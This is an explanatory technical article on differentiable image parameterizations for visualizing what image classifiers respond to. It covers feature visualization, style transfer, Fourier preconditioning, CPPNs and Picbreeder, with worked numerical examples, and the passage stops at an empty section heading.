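# CPPNs, 3D textures and other differentiable image parameterizations for neural network visualization

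## Optimizing an image against a neural network

A differentiable image parameterization is a function that turns a set of adjustable numbers into an image, and whose derivatives give the effect of each number on each pixel. Researchers and artists using one with a trained neural network choose a quantity to maximize, such as how strongly one part of the network responds to the image, and an optimizer adjusts the numbers until that quantity is high. The numbers can be pixel values, the weights of a small network that generates the image, or the colors on the surface of a 3D model. Changing the parameterization can change the image a great deal, even when the network and the quantity to maximize stay the same.

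The practice grew out of attempts to find out what image classifiers have learned.

### Inside an image classifier

Much of the early work uses GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu et al., 2014) introduced the network, which was built for an image recognition contest. It has 22 layers of trained weights, takes a 224 × 224 pixel color image and returns a probability for each of 1,000 classes.

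Most of those layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small grid of weights that slides across the layer's input. At each position, the filter multiplies its weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The map of totals from one filter is a channel. A layer's channels together form a block of numbers, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel. Each cell of the cube is a neuron, and its value is that neuron's activation. For example, the mixed4a stage of GoogLeNet, around the middle of the network, has 14 × 14 positions and 512 channels, so it has 100,352 neurons but only 512 different detectors, each applied at 196 positions.

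During training, an optimizer adjusts the weights so that the right class gets a high score. For visualization the weights stay frozen and the image changes instead. Let $x$ be the image and $f(x)$ the objective, meaning the number to maximize. Gradient ascent repeats one update:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

The gradient $\partial f/\partial x$ gives the rate at which $f$ rises as each of the 150,528 numbers in the image (224 × 224 pixels in three colors) increases. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass. Each update adds the gradient, multiplied by a small step size $\eta$, to the image. The updates reach a local maximum at best, and a different random starting image usually leads to a different picture.

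### From DeepDream to feature visualization

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) traces the method to a 2009 paper by Erhan and colleagues. It reached a wide public in June 2015 through *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka. They started from random noise and adjusted it toward the class "banana". This worked badly until they required the image to have statistics like those of natural photographs, such as correlated neighboring pixels. Images optimized for "dumbbell" showed a muscular arm attached, perhaps because the training photographs never showed a dumbbell without one.

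The same post described a looser procedure that starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever is already active in a chosen layer. A cloud that slightly resembles a bird becomes more birdlike, which raises the bird-related activations further, and after enough rounds a detailed bird appears in the sky. The same three authors published the code two weeks later in *DeepDream* (2015), and the method became known as DeepDream.

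DeepDream amplifies a whole layer. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill, went after smaller targets. Feature visualization means making an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a neural network, in order to see what that part responds to. The choice of part fixes the objective:

- For a neuron, it is the activation of one channel at one position.
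- For a channel, it takes in that channel's activations at all positions, which tends to fill the image with copies of one pattern.
- For a layer, it is the sum of all squared activations. This is the DeepDream objective.
- For a class, it is usually the raw score (the logit) that the network later converts into a probability.

Optimizing a class's raw score differs from optimizing its probability because the probabilities must add up to one. An optimizer can raise the probability of "banana" by lowering the scores of the other classes. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images from raw scores, though they noted that this may instead be because the conversion from scores to probabilities is hard to optimize through.

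Optimization helps to separate what the channel responds to from things that merely tend to appear with it. An alternative is to search a large collection of photographs for those that activate the channel most, but each photograph contains many of these accompanying things.

### High-frequency noise and random transformations

Plain gradient ascent on pixels fills the image with fine, repetitive patterns that activate the target strongly but look like nothing recognizable to a person. These patterns are made of high spatial frequencies, where brightness alternates over a pixel or two. Natural photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, which vary slowly across the image.

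*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traces part of the cause to the network's architecture. Many networks contain layers whose filters advance two pixels at a time. GoogLeNet's first layer does this with filters seven pixels wide, so the number of filter positions covering each pixel alternates between three and four along one axis and ranges from 9 to 16 in two dimensions. The gradient flows back through the same positions, so if all weights were equal, some pixels would receive nearly twice as much of it as their neighbors. This imbalance is unrelated to the picture and produces a checkerboard pattern. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, so only that value's position passes any gradient back. Odena and colleagues suspected that this adds a second, less regular pattern.

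Olah and colleagues did not think this settled the matter. They also saw a close relation to adversarial examples, which are images with changes that are too small for a person to notice but make a classifier give a wrong answer.

Transformation robustness is the simplest effective countermeasure. Before each step, the program shifts the image by a few random pixels (jitter), rescales it slightly and perhaps rotates it. The optimizer therefore increases the average of $f(\tau(x))$ over random transformations $\tau$. The checkerboard falls on different pixels at each step and partly cancels. Odena and colleagues showed this with DeepDream, where artifacts were severe when the network stayed at a fixed position over the image and weaker when the position changed every step. The transformations also favor patterns that keep $f$ high after a small shift, such as an eye or a patch of fur, over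 patterns that depend on exact pixel alignment.

For most images in *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps with jitter of up to 16 pixels, rescaling by up to 5%, rotation by up to 5 degrees, and a second jitter of up to 8 pixels. Such transformations lower the objective, but a higher objective does not mean a more useful picture. In the tutorial for Lucid, a software library that came out of this work, the objective for one mixed4a channel after 512 steps is 2,420 with no transformations, 1,853 with a two-pixel jitter, and 1,196 with a full set. These are single runs, and some of the drop probably comes from scoring a shifted and rotated copy of the image.

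### Replacing the pixels with a function

With random transformations, the optimizer still adjusts pixels. Olah and colleagues changed what it adjusts, and thought this was probably their largest technical contribution. Their Fourier parameterization describes the image by the strengths of its spatial frequencies, rescaled so that coarse structure changes more readily than fine detail, and also removes the typical correlations between colors. In the Lucid tutorial, a different mixed4a channel reaches 809 with pixels and 1,191 with the Fourier version, both after 512 steps. Again there is one run of each, but here both runs use the same objective and transformations.

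The general form is

$$x = g(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is any list of parameters and $g$ is a differentiable function that turns them into an image. This is what "differentiable image parameterization" means. (The obvious abbreviation, DIP, also stands for "deep image prior", a different idea.) The optimizer now maximizes $f(g(\theta))$, and the chain rule supplies the gradient it needs:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_j} = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \, \frac{\partial x_i}{\partial \theta_j}$$

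The first factor is the same pixel gradient as before and comes from the classifier. The second is the rate at which pixel $i$ changes with parameter $j$, and comes from $g$. The classifier and $g$ don't depend on each other's inner workings, so anyone who can differentiate an image-making process can attach it to an existing classifier without retraining anything.

A two-pixel image makes this concrete. Let a single brightness parameter $\theta$ set the first pixel to $\theta$ and the second to $\theta/2$, and let the objective be $f = 3x_1 - x_2$, which rewards a bright first pixel and a dark second one. The pixel gradient is $(3, -1)$. The pixels change with $\theta$ at rates $(1, 0.5)$. So

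$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} = 3 \cdot 1 + (-1) \cdot 0.5 = 2.5$$

At $\theta = 0.4$, the image is $(0.4, 0.2)$ and the objective is 1.0. A gradient ascent step with step size 0.1 moves $\theta$ to 0.65 and the image to $(0.65, 0.325)$, which raises the objective to 1.625. The same step applied directly to the pixels would have given $(0.7, 0.1)$ and an objective of 2.0. The parameterized step brightens the second pixel, even though darkening it would increase the objective, because the two pixels can only change together. Real parameterizations couple thousands of pixels in this way.

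Researchers still use both pixels and frequencies. Zhu and Cangelosi combine Fourier coefficients with random jitter, scaling and rotation, and use this method on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) also optimizes in frequency space, but holds the strength of every frequency constant and optimizes only the phases, which determine where each wave sits in the image. *SALVE* (2025) optimizes pixels, with random transformations and penalties on noise, to visualize features that a second network has extracted from the classifier's activations.

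### Neural style transfer

The objective can also compare an image with other images. In *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) used such an objective to redraw a photograph in the style of a painting. They ran the photograph, the painting and an image of white noise through a 19-layer classifier called VGG, then adjusted the noise until its activations resembled the photograph's in one respect and the painting's in another.

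Write the activations of a layer as a table $F$ with one row per channel and one column per position, and let $P$ be the same table for the photograph. The content loss compares them cell by cell:

$$L_{content} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} (F_{ij} - P_{ij})^2$$

It is small only when the same channels are active in the same places. Style needs a measure that ignores place, and for this Gatys and colleagues took the Gram matrix, a table of how strongly pairs of channels are active together over an image:

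$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

With $A$ as the painting's Gram matrix, $N$ channels and $M$ positions, the style loss of one layer is

$$E = \frac{1}{4N^2M^2} \sum_{i,j} (G_{ij} - A_{ij})^2$$

In a layer with two channels and three positions, image B below has the same activations as image A, but in different positions. Image C matches A in the first channel, but its second-channel activations are in different positions.

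| Image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | $G_{11}$, $G_{12}$, $G_{22}$ | Content loss against A | Style loss against A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 3 | 5, 5, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 3, 1 | 5, 5, 10 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 2, 0, 1 | 0, 3, 1 | 5, 1, 10 | 7 | 0.22 |

For A, $G_{12} = 2 \cdot 1 + 0 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot 3 = 5$. Moving both channels together doesn't change any of these sums, so B matches A exactly in style but poorly in content. Both channels are active at the first and third positions in A, but they overlap only at the third in C, and $G_{12}$ falls to 1. If channel 1 responded to swirls and channel 2 to yellow, A and B would both have yellow swirls, while C would have swirls and yellow mostly in separate places.

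The total loss is $\alpha L_{content} + \beta L_{style}$, where $L_{style}$ is a weighted sum of $E$ over several layers. Gatys and colleagues took content from one fairly high layer and style from five layers at different depths, and set $\alpha/\beta$ to 1/1,000 or 1/10,000. Usually no image satisfies both terms completely, so the ratio is a matter of taste. In the later conference version, *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Gatys, Ecker and Bethge also tried starting from the photograph or the painting instead of noise. The starting image biased the layout somewhat but had no strong effect.

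Gram matrices are also useful for feature visualization, where a single optimized image can be misleading. The image optimized for one mixed4a channel showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the channel responded to the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then optimized several images at once, with a bonus for dissimilar Gram matrices. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the channel responded to fur texture instead. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a furlike color and texture. However, the pressure to differ can introduce features unrelated to the channel.

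### The 2018 article and the Lucid library

By 2018 several groups had optimized images through unusual parameterizations, each for its own purpose. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Mordvintsev, Pezzotti, Schubert and Olah, Distill, July 25, 2018) treated these parameterizations as one subject. It presented six demonstrations and gave four reasons why the choice of parameterization matters: it can make optimization easier, change which solution the optimizer reaches, add constraints, and make it possible to optimize objects other than flat images.

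| Demonstration | What the optimizer adjusts | Developed by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned interpolation between two visualizations | One shared image plus a separate one for each frame | Olah |
| Style transfer on a network other than VGG | Rescaled Fourier coefficients | Mordvintsev |
| Images from a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) | Weights of a small network that maps position to color | Mordvintsev |
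| Semi-transparent images | Color and opacity of each pixel | Mordvintsev, with some work by Olah |
| Textures for 3D models | The flat image wrapped around the model | Mordvintsev, with some work by Olah |
| Style transfer onto 3D models | The same flat image | Mordvintsev, with some work by Olah |

Pezzotti and Schubert refined the published versions. Pezzotti drafted the text, and Schubert made most of the final notebooks, one for each demonstration, so readers could rerun the code in a browser.

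The notebooks run on Lucid, which Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced in March of that year as a successor to the DeepDream code, in a Google post also titled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Lucid keeps the objective, the random transformations and the parameterization separate, so a user can swap pixels for a CPPN in one line and leave the rest unchanged, as a fair comparison of parameterizations requires. The library is built on TensorFlow but, according to its documentation, does not support version 2. ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the repository as archived and last updated in February 2023.

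### Kinds of evidence

Mordvintsev and colleagues mostly offered demonstrations, which prove that something can be done but don't show how often it fails. Theory can explain why changing the parameterization should alter the outcome, usually in a case simple enough to solve by hand, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is in a real network. Controlled comparisons measure that effect by changing the parameterization while holding the objective, network and number of steps fixed. The two Lucid scores, one for pixels and one for Fourier coefficients, are a very small example. Benchmarks make methods comparable by scoring many outputs with a fixed rule, but the scorer is often another neural network, and an optimized image may exploit that network's quirks just as it exploits a classifier's. Tests with observers measure whether the images help people predict what a network responds to.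 These tests come closest to the original purpose of feature visualization, though their results depend on the task the experimenters set.

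## The theory of why parameterization changes the result

If pixels and some other set of parameters can both produce every image, the objective has the same maxima either way. But the choice of parameters changes the optimizer's path, which can determine which maximum it finds and how far it gets before the program stops. Of the four reasons in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, easier optimization has the most complete mathematical explanation, and its algebra helps with the other three.

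### Preconditioning

Suppose the parameterization is linear, so that $x = A\theta$ for a fixed matrix $A$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $A^\top \nabla f$, where $\nabla f$ is the pixel gradient. One step of gradient ascent changes the parameters by $\eta A^\top \nabla f$, and multiplying by $A$ gives the change in the image:

$$\Delta x = A \, \Delta\theta = \eta \, A A^\top \nabla f$$

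Ordinary ascent on pixels has $\Delta x = \eta \nabla f$, so optimizing $\theta$ has the same effect as optimizing pixels after multiplying the gradient by $AA^\top$. This matrix is a preconditioner, which rescales and mixes the gradient before the optimizer takes a step. Conversely, any fixed, symmetric, positive definite preconditioner can be factored as $AA^\top$ and so corresponds to some parameterization.

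As an example, describe two pixels by a common brightness $c$ and a difference $d$, with $x_1 = 2c + d$ and $x_2 = 2c - d$. Then

$$AA^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the pixel gradient $(3, -1)$ from the earlier two-pixel example becomes $(12, 4)$. Again the second pixel brightens, but this parameterization can still produce every two-pixel image. The gradient $(3, -1)$ is the sum of a common part $(1, 1)$ and a difference $(2, -2)$, and the preconditioner multiplies the common part by 8 and the difference by 2. That is a ratio of four, although $c$ has only twice the weight of $d$, because $A$ acts once on the gradient and again on the resulting step.

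A small enough step still raises the objective, because the rate of increase is $\nabla f^\top A A^\top \nabla f = \lVert A^\top \nabla f \rVert^2$, which is never negative. If $A$ is invertible, $AA^\top \nabla f$ is zero only where $\nabla f$ is zero, so no maximum appears or disappears.

The benefit is clearest when an objective curves much more sharply in one direction than in another. For example, $f = -\frac{1}{2}(100u^2 + v^2)$ peaks at zero. A step size of 0.01 brings $u$ to zero in one step but removes only 1% of $v$ per step, so $v$ needs about 460 steps to shrink to a hundredth of its starting value. Any step size above 0.02 makes $u$ overshoot by more each time. Substituting $u = u'/10$ changes the objective to $-\frac{1}{2}(u'^2 + v^2)$, and a single step of size 1 then reaches the peak.

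For a nonlinear parameterization $x = g(\theta)$, the matrix is $JJ^\top$, which changes with $\theta$. Here $J$ is the Jacobian of $g$, the table of derivatives $\partial x_i / \partial \theta_j$. For example, Lucent, a version of Lucid for PyTorch, passes its images through the logistic sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, which maps any number into the range 0 to 1. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at mid-gray and 0.0475 at a brightness of 0.95. A pixel's speed depends on the square of this slope, so a nearly white pixel moves about 28 times more slowly than a gray one under the same gradient.

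*Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) proves that this equivalence is exact in continuous time, where steps are infinitely small. With ordinary steps, it is only approximate. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) bounds the error for a related family of optimizers. The error depends on how smooth the mapping is and on the step size.

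The path an algorithm takes during training can matter even when every algorithm converges to the same solution. In a small regression problem from *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, that shared solution fitted some of the noise in the data. Some algorithms passed close to the true answer before converging, so stopping them early gave a much lower error. A test on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, compared an ordinary network with one in which products of weights replaced the weights of the first layer. Both reached 85% accuracy. Adding random noise pixels doubled the number of inputs and lowered the ordinary network's accuracy to 71%, while the reparameterized network still reached 85%.

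Feature visualization usually stops early too. Olah and colleagues found that gradient descent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially. An image after 512 or 2,560 steps is therefore probably an intermediate point on the optimization path.

### Fourier coefficients and Adam

An image is a sum of waves, each with its own direction and spatial frequency. Let $k$ be the number of cycles a wave completes across the image. In the Fourier parameterization, the parameters are one set of coefficients per wave. The program divides each coefficient by $k$ and adds up the waves with an inverse Fourier transform. Coefficients of equal size therefore give strong coarse waves and weak fine ones, much as in photographs, where a wave's strength falls roughly as $1/k$.

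Olah and colleagues chose this scaling because a good first guess for a preconditioner is one that removes the correlations in the data and equalizes its variance. The Fourier transform removes correlations between pixels if those correlations are the same everywhere in the image. The scaling is still a guess because it relies on the statistics of photographs, which may not match the curvature of the objective.

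Under plain gradient ascent, the factor $1/k$ enters twice, as the 2 did in the two-pixel example, so each wave in the image moves in proportion to $1/k^2$. Olah and colleagues instead used the Adam optimizer, with a learning rate of 0.05. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradients, which nearly cancels one of the two factors. All coefficients then move at about the same speed, so the waves in the image move in proportion to $1/k$.

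A coarse wave with 4 cycles across a 224-pixel image has 56 pixels per cycle, and a fine wave with 40 cycles has 5.6. The table gives the change in the coarse wave divided by the change in the fine one.

| Method | Equal pixel gradients | Fine gradient five times stronger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels, plain gradient ascent | 1 | 0.2 |
| Fourier, plain gradient ascent | 100 | 20 |
| Fourier, Adam | about 10 | about 10 |

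The last row assumes that the gradients keep the same sign from step to step. Random jitter breaks this assumption more at fine scales, because a one-pixel shift changes the phase of the 40-cycle wave by 64 degrees and that of the 4-cycle wave by only 6. Parts of the gradient tied to the network's pixel grid, such as the checkerboard pattern, therefore cancel sooner in the fine waves.

Without the division by $k$, the Fourier transform is just a rotation of the coordinates (with the usual normalization), so $AA^\top$ is the identity. Plain gradient ascent would then produce exactly the same images as it does with pixels, but Adam would not. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) explains that this is because Adam squares individual gradient entries, and squaring before a rotation gives a different result from squaring after it. Singh trained copies of a transformer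 that started as the same function but used rotated coordinates inside each attention head. Under Adam, the copies diverged at the first step. By the end of training, the weight products that determine attention differed by 56%, while copies trained with gradient descent remained indistinguishable. The experiments trained weights rather than images, but the algebra is the same.

Adam may also suit pixels particularly poorly. Singh cites work that describes it as steepest descent with the length of a step measured by its largest single entry. Such a step changes every pixel by about the same amount, regardless of how much that pixel matters. Olah and colleagues found that this direction contained more high frequencies than the ordinary gradient, while the direction from the Fourier parameterization contained fewer.

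Libraries implement this scaling differently. The constant part of an image has $k = 0$ and can't be divided by $k$, so *Source code for visual.images*, from another PyTorch library, gives it the scale of the lowest-frequency wave. The power of $k$ is also adjustable. Lucent's default is 1, but *Feature-visualization* (a PyTorch port of Lucid, not the 2017 article) in effect divides by $k^{1.5}$. With the Adam variant it uses, the ratio between the two waves above would be about 32 instead of 10. Visualizations from different libraries can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

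### Color decorrelation

The Fourier transform leaves the correlations between colors in place. In photographs, red, green and blue mostly rise and fall together, because a brighter surface usually has more of all three. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training photographs and used them to build a second linear map, from three uncorrelated color parameters to red, green and blue. The *Feature-visualization* port contains such a matrix:

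$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.26 & 0.09 & 0.02 \\ 0.27 & 0.00 & -0.05 \\ 0.27 & -0.09 & 0.03 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows are red, green and blue. Increasing the first parameter brightens all three colors almost equally, the second shifts the color from blue toward red, and the third shifts it from green toward magenta. The columns have lengths of about 0.46, 0.13 and 0.06. Under plain gradient ascent, brightness therefore changes about 13 times as readily as the red–blue balance and 56 times as readily as the green–magenta balance. Under Adam, the factors are roughly 4 and 7.5.

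If the pixel gradient is $(1, 0, 0)$, only more red would raise the objective. Multiplying this gradient by $AA^\top$ gives a step proportional to $(0.076, 0.069, 0.063)$, a slightly reddish gray. Saturated color emerges only if the gradient points toward it for many steps.

The article describes factoring the color correlations by Cholesky decomposition, while the port labels its matrix as the square root from a singular value decomposition. Both methods give an $A$ with the same $AA^\top$, so plain gradient ascent would update the image identically with either. But the two versions of $A$ differ by a rotation, which affects Adam's updates.

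### Basins of attraction

Feature visualization objectives have many local maxima. The basin of attraction of a maximum is the set of starting points from which an optimizer reaches it. An invertible reparameterization leaves the maxima where they are but can move the borders between their basins.

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), a doctoral thesis by Miani, gives an example small enough to plot. An optimizer adjusts the center and width of a bell curve to fit a one-dimensional landscape with one high peak and several lower ones. The width can be expressed as the variance, its logarithm, or its reciprocal. With the same starting point, the same objective and very small steps, the variance version reached the global maximum, while the other two ended at a local one.

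In *Neural reparameterization improves structural optimization*, Hoyer, Sohl-Dickstein and Greydanus (2019) designed bridges and buildings, where the objective value shows which design is better. The usual method optimizes the density of material at each point on a grid. They instead optimized the weights of a neural network that outputs the densities. Over 116 design tasks, their method produced the best design 50% more often than the best baseline did. This is good evidence that reparameterization can lead to better solutions to hard problems, but the evidence is harder to apply to feature visualization, where a higher score can just mean more noise.

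### Shared parameters and aligned interpolation

Mordvintsev and colleagues deliberately changed the basins to show how two neurons interact. They used a series of images that gradually shifts from one neuron's objective to the other's. Each frame maximizes $(1 - w) f_1 + w f_2$, where $w$ rises from 0 to 1 over the series. When each frame starts from its own noise, an eye may appear at the top left of one frame and the bottom right of the next. These differences in layout hide the smaller differences caused by the changing objective.

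Their solution gives every frame $i$ an image of its own plus one that all frames share:

$$P_i = \sigma(P_{\text{unique},i} + P_{\text{shared}})$$

The shared image usually has a lower resolution, so it contributes more to layout than to detail. Each frame's own part has full resolution, so the parameterization can still produce any image.

The article explains the effect with a toy loss, $L(z) = (z^2 - 1)^2$, which has minima at $z = 1$ and $z = -1$. Two variables $x$ and $y$ each minimize it, so the pair has four solutions: two aligned, with equal signs, and two unaligned. The downhill direction for one variable is $-L'(z) = 4z(1 - z^2)$. From the start $(0.2, -0.05)$, this gives

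$$-L'(0.2) = 0.768, \qquad -L'(-0.05) \approx -0.200$$

If the optimizer treats $x$ and $y$ separately, $x$ increases at a rate of about 0.77 and $y$ decreases at a rate of 0.20, and they end at $(1, -1)$.

We now write $x = a + s$ and $y = b + s$, with $s$ shared. The parameter $a$ moves at 0.768 and $b$ at $-0.200$. Since $s$ affects both losses, it moves at the sum, 0.568. So $x$ moves at about $+1.34$ and $y$ at about $+0.37$. Both now rise, $y$ soon crosses zero, and the pair ends at $(1, 1)$.

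The unaligned solutions still exist, and an exactly opposite start, such as $(0.2, -0.2)$, leaves $s$ unchanged and ends at one as before. But near zero, sharing makes the average of $x$ and $y$ grow as $e^{12t}$ instead of $e^{4t}$, while their difference still grows as $e^{4t}$. As a result, only starts that are almost exactly opposite still end unaligned.

The coupling gets stronger with more frames. If we ignore the sigmoid and the difference in resolution, each frame moves by its own gradient plus the sum of all the frames' gradients. With six frames, a pattern that has the same gradient in every frame therefore grows seven times as fast as one whose gradients cancel across the series.

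The published animation isn't a clean test of this explanation, because Mordvintsev and colleagues also added a penalty on differences between neighboring frames. The penalty changes the objective, and they did not measure how much of the alignment came from the penalty and how much from the parameterization.

### Added constraints

A parameterization that can't produce every image can change where the optimizer stops as well as the path it takes. In the earlier example with pixels $\theta$ and $\theta/2$, the image must stay on a line. The optimizer stops when $J^\top \nabla f = 0$, which happens whenever the gradient is perpendicular to that line, even if changing the pixels independently would still raise the objective. The result is the best image the parameterization can produce, or at least a local maximum among those images.

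*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deep Network with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* imposes such a constraint. Its method, MACO, optimizes only the phases of the waves and holds their strengths (magnitudes) constant, which leaves about half as many free numbers as an unconstrained image has. Fine waves therefore cannot grow at all, whereas dividing by $k$ only slows their growth and still lets them become strong if their gradient persists. The paper reports better results than earlier methods and presents the constraint as a way to stay among natural images. The constraint alone cannot guarantee this, since combining the magnitudes of natural images with random phases gives cloudy noise.

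Some parameterizations favor certain images without ruling out others. For example, a coordinate network, which computes a color from a position, can in principle represent fine detail but tends to produce smooth images first.

### Averages over backgrounds and views

The fourth reason concerns objects with more freedom than a single image has. A semi-transparent picture looks different on every background, and a 3D model looks different from every angle, but a classifier accepts only one flat image at a time. Mordvintsev and colleagues therefore let the parameters define a family of images and sample one or a few of them at each step. Write $R(\theta, v)$ for the image of object $\theta$ under condition $v$, which may be a background or a camera position. The objective becomes an average:

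$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_v \left[ f(R(\theta, v)) \right]$$

The gradient from one random $v$ is a noisy estimate of the gradient of $F$, and many small steps average out the noise. The random transformations in ordinary feature visualization have the same form, where $v$ is a shift or rotation.

A single background isn't enough to determine a pixel's opacity. If a pixel has color $c$ and opacity $\alpha$ and lies on a background $b$, the classifier receives $\alpha c + (1 - \alpha) b$. On black, where $b = 0$, a half-transparent pixel with $c = 0.8$ and an opaque one with $c = 0.4$ both give 0.4, so any objective computed from the classifier's input gives them the same score. On white, where $b = 1$, the first gives 0.9 and the second still gives 0.4. Only an objective averaged over both backgrounds can favor transparency where the background doesn't matter. Similarly, a single view of a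 3D model gives no gradient for the surface on the far side.

The average covers only the sampled conditions, so an object optimized against smooth noise backgrounds, or with a camera that always points at its center, may score much lower under other conditions.

### A test with many resolutions

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, applied several of these ideas to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP turns the image and the text into lists of 512 numbers, and the score measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. Instead of optimizing pixels, Fort and Whitaker built the image from layers $P_r$ of increasing resolution, from $1 \times 1$ to $224 \times 224$, all enlarged to full size and added:

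$$I = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \tanh\left(\sum_r \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\right)$$

The hyperbolic tangent keeps the result between 0 and 1. All layers change at the same time.

Building the image as a sum of enlarged layers doesn't restrict which images are possible, because the finest layer alone can produce any image. The effect therefore has to come from the preconditioner. Suppose that enlarging a layer copies each value over a block of pixels. If all pixels have the same gradient, the single value in the $1 \times 1$ layer receives the sum over 50,176 pixels, and its change is added to every pixel. The finest layer contributes only $1/50{,}176$ as much. If the gradient is instead a fine checkerboard, it sums to nearly zero in the coarse layers, so the pattern grows almost entirely through the finest ones. Plain gradient steps therefore change coarse structure much faster than fine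 structure, even without a Fourier transform or Adam.

Fort and Whitaker used plain stochastic gradient descent for 100 steps, with three CLIP models at once and 32 randomly shifted, noisy copies of the image per step. They compared three versions:

- Raw pixels gave noise.
- Raw pixels with the random copies and all three models gave some structure but no coherent picture.
- The layered version gave a recognizable image.

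In other runs, the method used text to produce images of volcanic eruptions, winter scenes in Cambridge and roughly correct national flags. It also recovered the main contents and style of photographs from the 512 CLIP numbers for each one, about 1/300 as many numbers as the photograph contains.

The step from the second version to the third changes only the parameterization, so it supports the theory more directly than a set of good results would. The comparison is still made by eye, on a few selected images. Fort and Whitaker also found that the layers were not enough without the random shifts and noise. Quality varied between runs and prompts, and some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason.

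Fort and Whitaker also found that the power at each frequency in a generated image fell as about $1/k^2$, as in natural photographs. This is limited evidence about what the network has learned, because a parameterization that favors coarse structure pushes the spectrum in that direction anyway. Fort and Whitaker say that they have no complete theory of why using many resolutions prevents noise so well. The preconditioner explains why coarse shapes appear first, but not why those shapes look like a volcano.

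### Easy to reach, or faithful to the network

Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their preconditioner only speeds up the search or also leads it to different maxima. Ordinary gradient descent kept making slow progress, so it might eventually reach similar images. But the preconditioner seems to reduce high-frequency patterns even without other countermeasures, which suggests that it affects which maximum the search reaches. A direct test would need runs long enough to converge, which they didn't have.

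Even a full answer would not settle whether the images represent the network faithfully. The algebra predicts which images are easy to reach from a given gradient. A noisy image and a smooth one can both activate a channel strongly, and Fort and Whitaker treat both kinds as genuine solutions to the same problem. Choosing the smooth one relies on knowledge about photographs that the experimenter put into $g$. That choice removes a distraction if the channel responds mainly to shapes in real photographs, but it hides part of what the channel does if the channel relies on fine patterns that people overlook. The equations are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires measuring how the channel responds to real photographs.

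## Demonstrations with coordinate networks

A small coordinate network computes all the colors in an image with the same few thousand weights, so it can't produce every image, as pixels or Fourier coefficients can. Researchers evolved images with such networks for years before *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* used gradient ascent to optimize a network for feature visualization.

### Bred images

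In 1991, the computer artist Karl Sims evolved pictures from formulas that turned each pixel's position into a color. The computer made random variations on a formula, and a viewer picked which of the resulting pictures to vary next. Kenneth Stanley's compositional pattern-producing networks, or CPPNs (2007), replace the formula with a small neural network. Stanley was inspired by the development of organisms, in which the same genes shape the left and right sides of a body.

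The neurons of a CPPN use a mixture of activation functions that favor regular patterns. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) lists sine, cosine and Gaussian functions alongside more ordinary ones. Its Gaussian, $2e^{-x^2} - 1$, has the same value at $x$ and $-x$ (about 0.56 at both 0.5 and -0.5, for example), so a neuron that applies it to $x$ draws a pattern whose left and right halves mirror each other. Any later neuron that depends only on this one is symmetric too, but a neuron that also receives $x$ directly can make the two halves differ a little. A neuron that applies sine to $x$ draws stripes.

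The website Picbreeder let the public breed CPPN images. A visitor chose one or more parents from 15 images, and an algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) mutated and crossed their networks to make the next 15. NEAT starts with very small networks and occasionally adds a neuron or a connection, so the wiring evolves along with the weights. Visitors could publish an image, and others could breed it further. Most CPPNs produce shapeless blobs, but Picbreeder's users found thousands of interesting images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple, usually without aiming for them from the start.

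Researchers still breed CPPN images. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) rebuilds Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of the human visitors. *Limbomorphs* (2026) gives the network time as an extra input to produce an animation. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) replaces the viewer with a computed reward for images built out of parts.

### Evolution against a classifier

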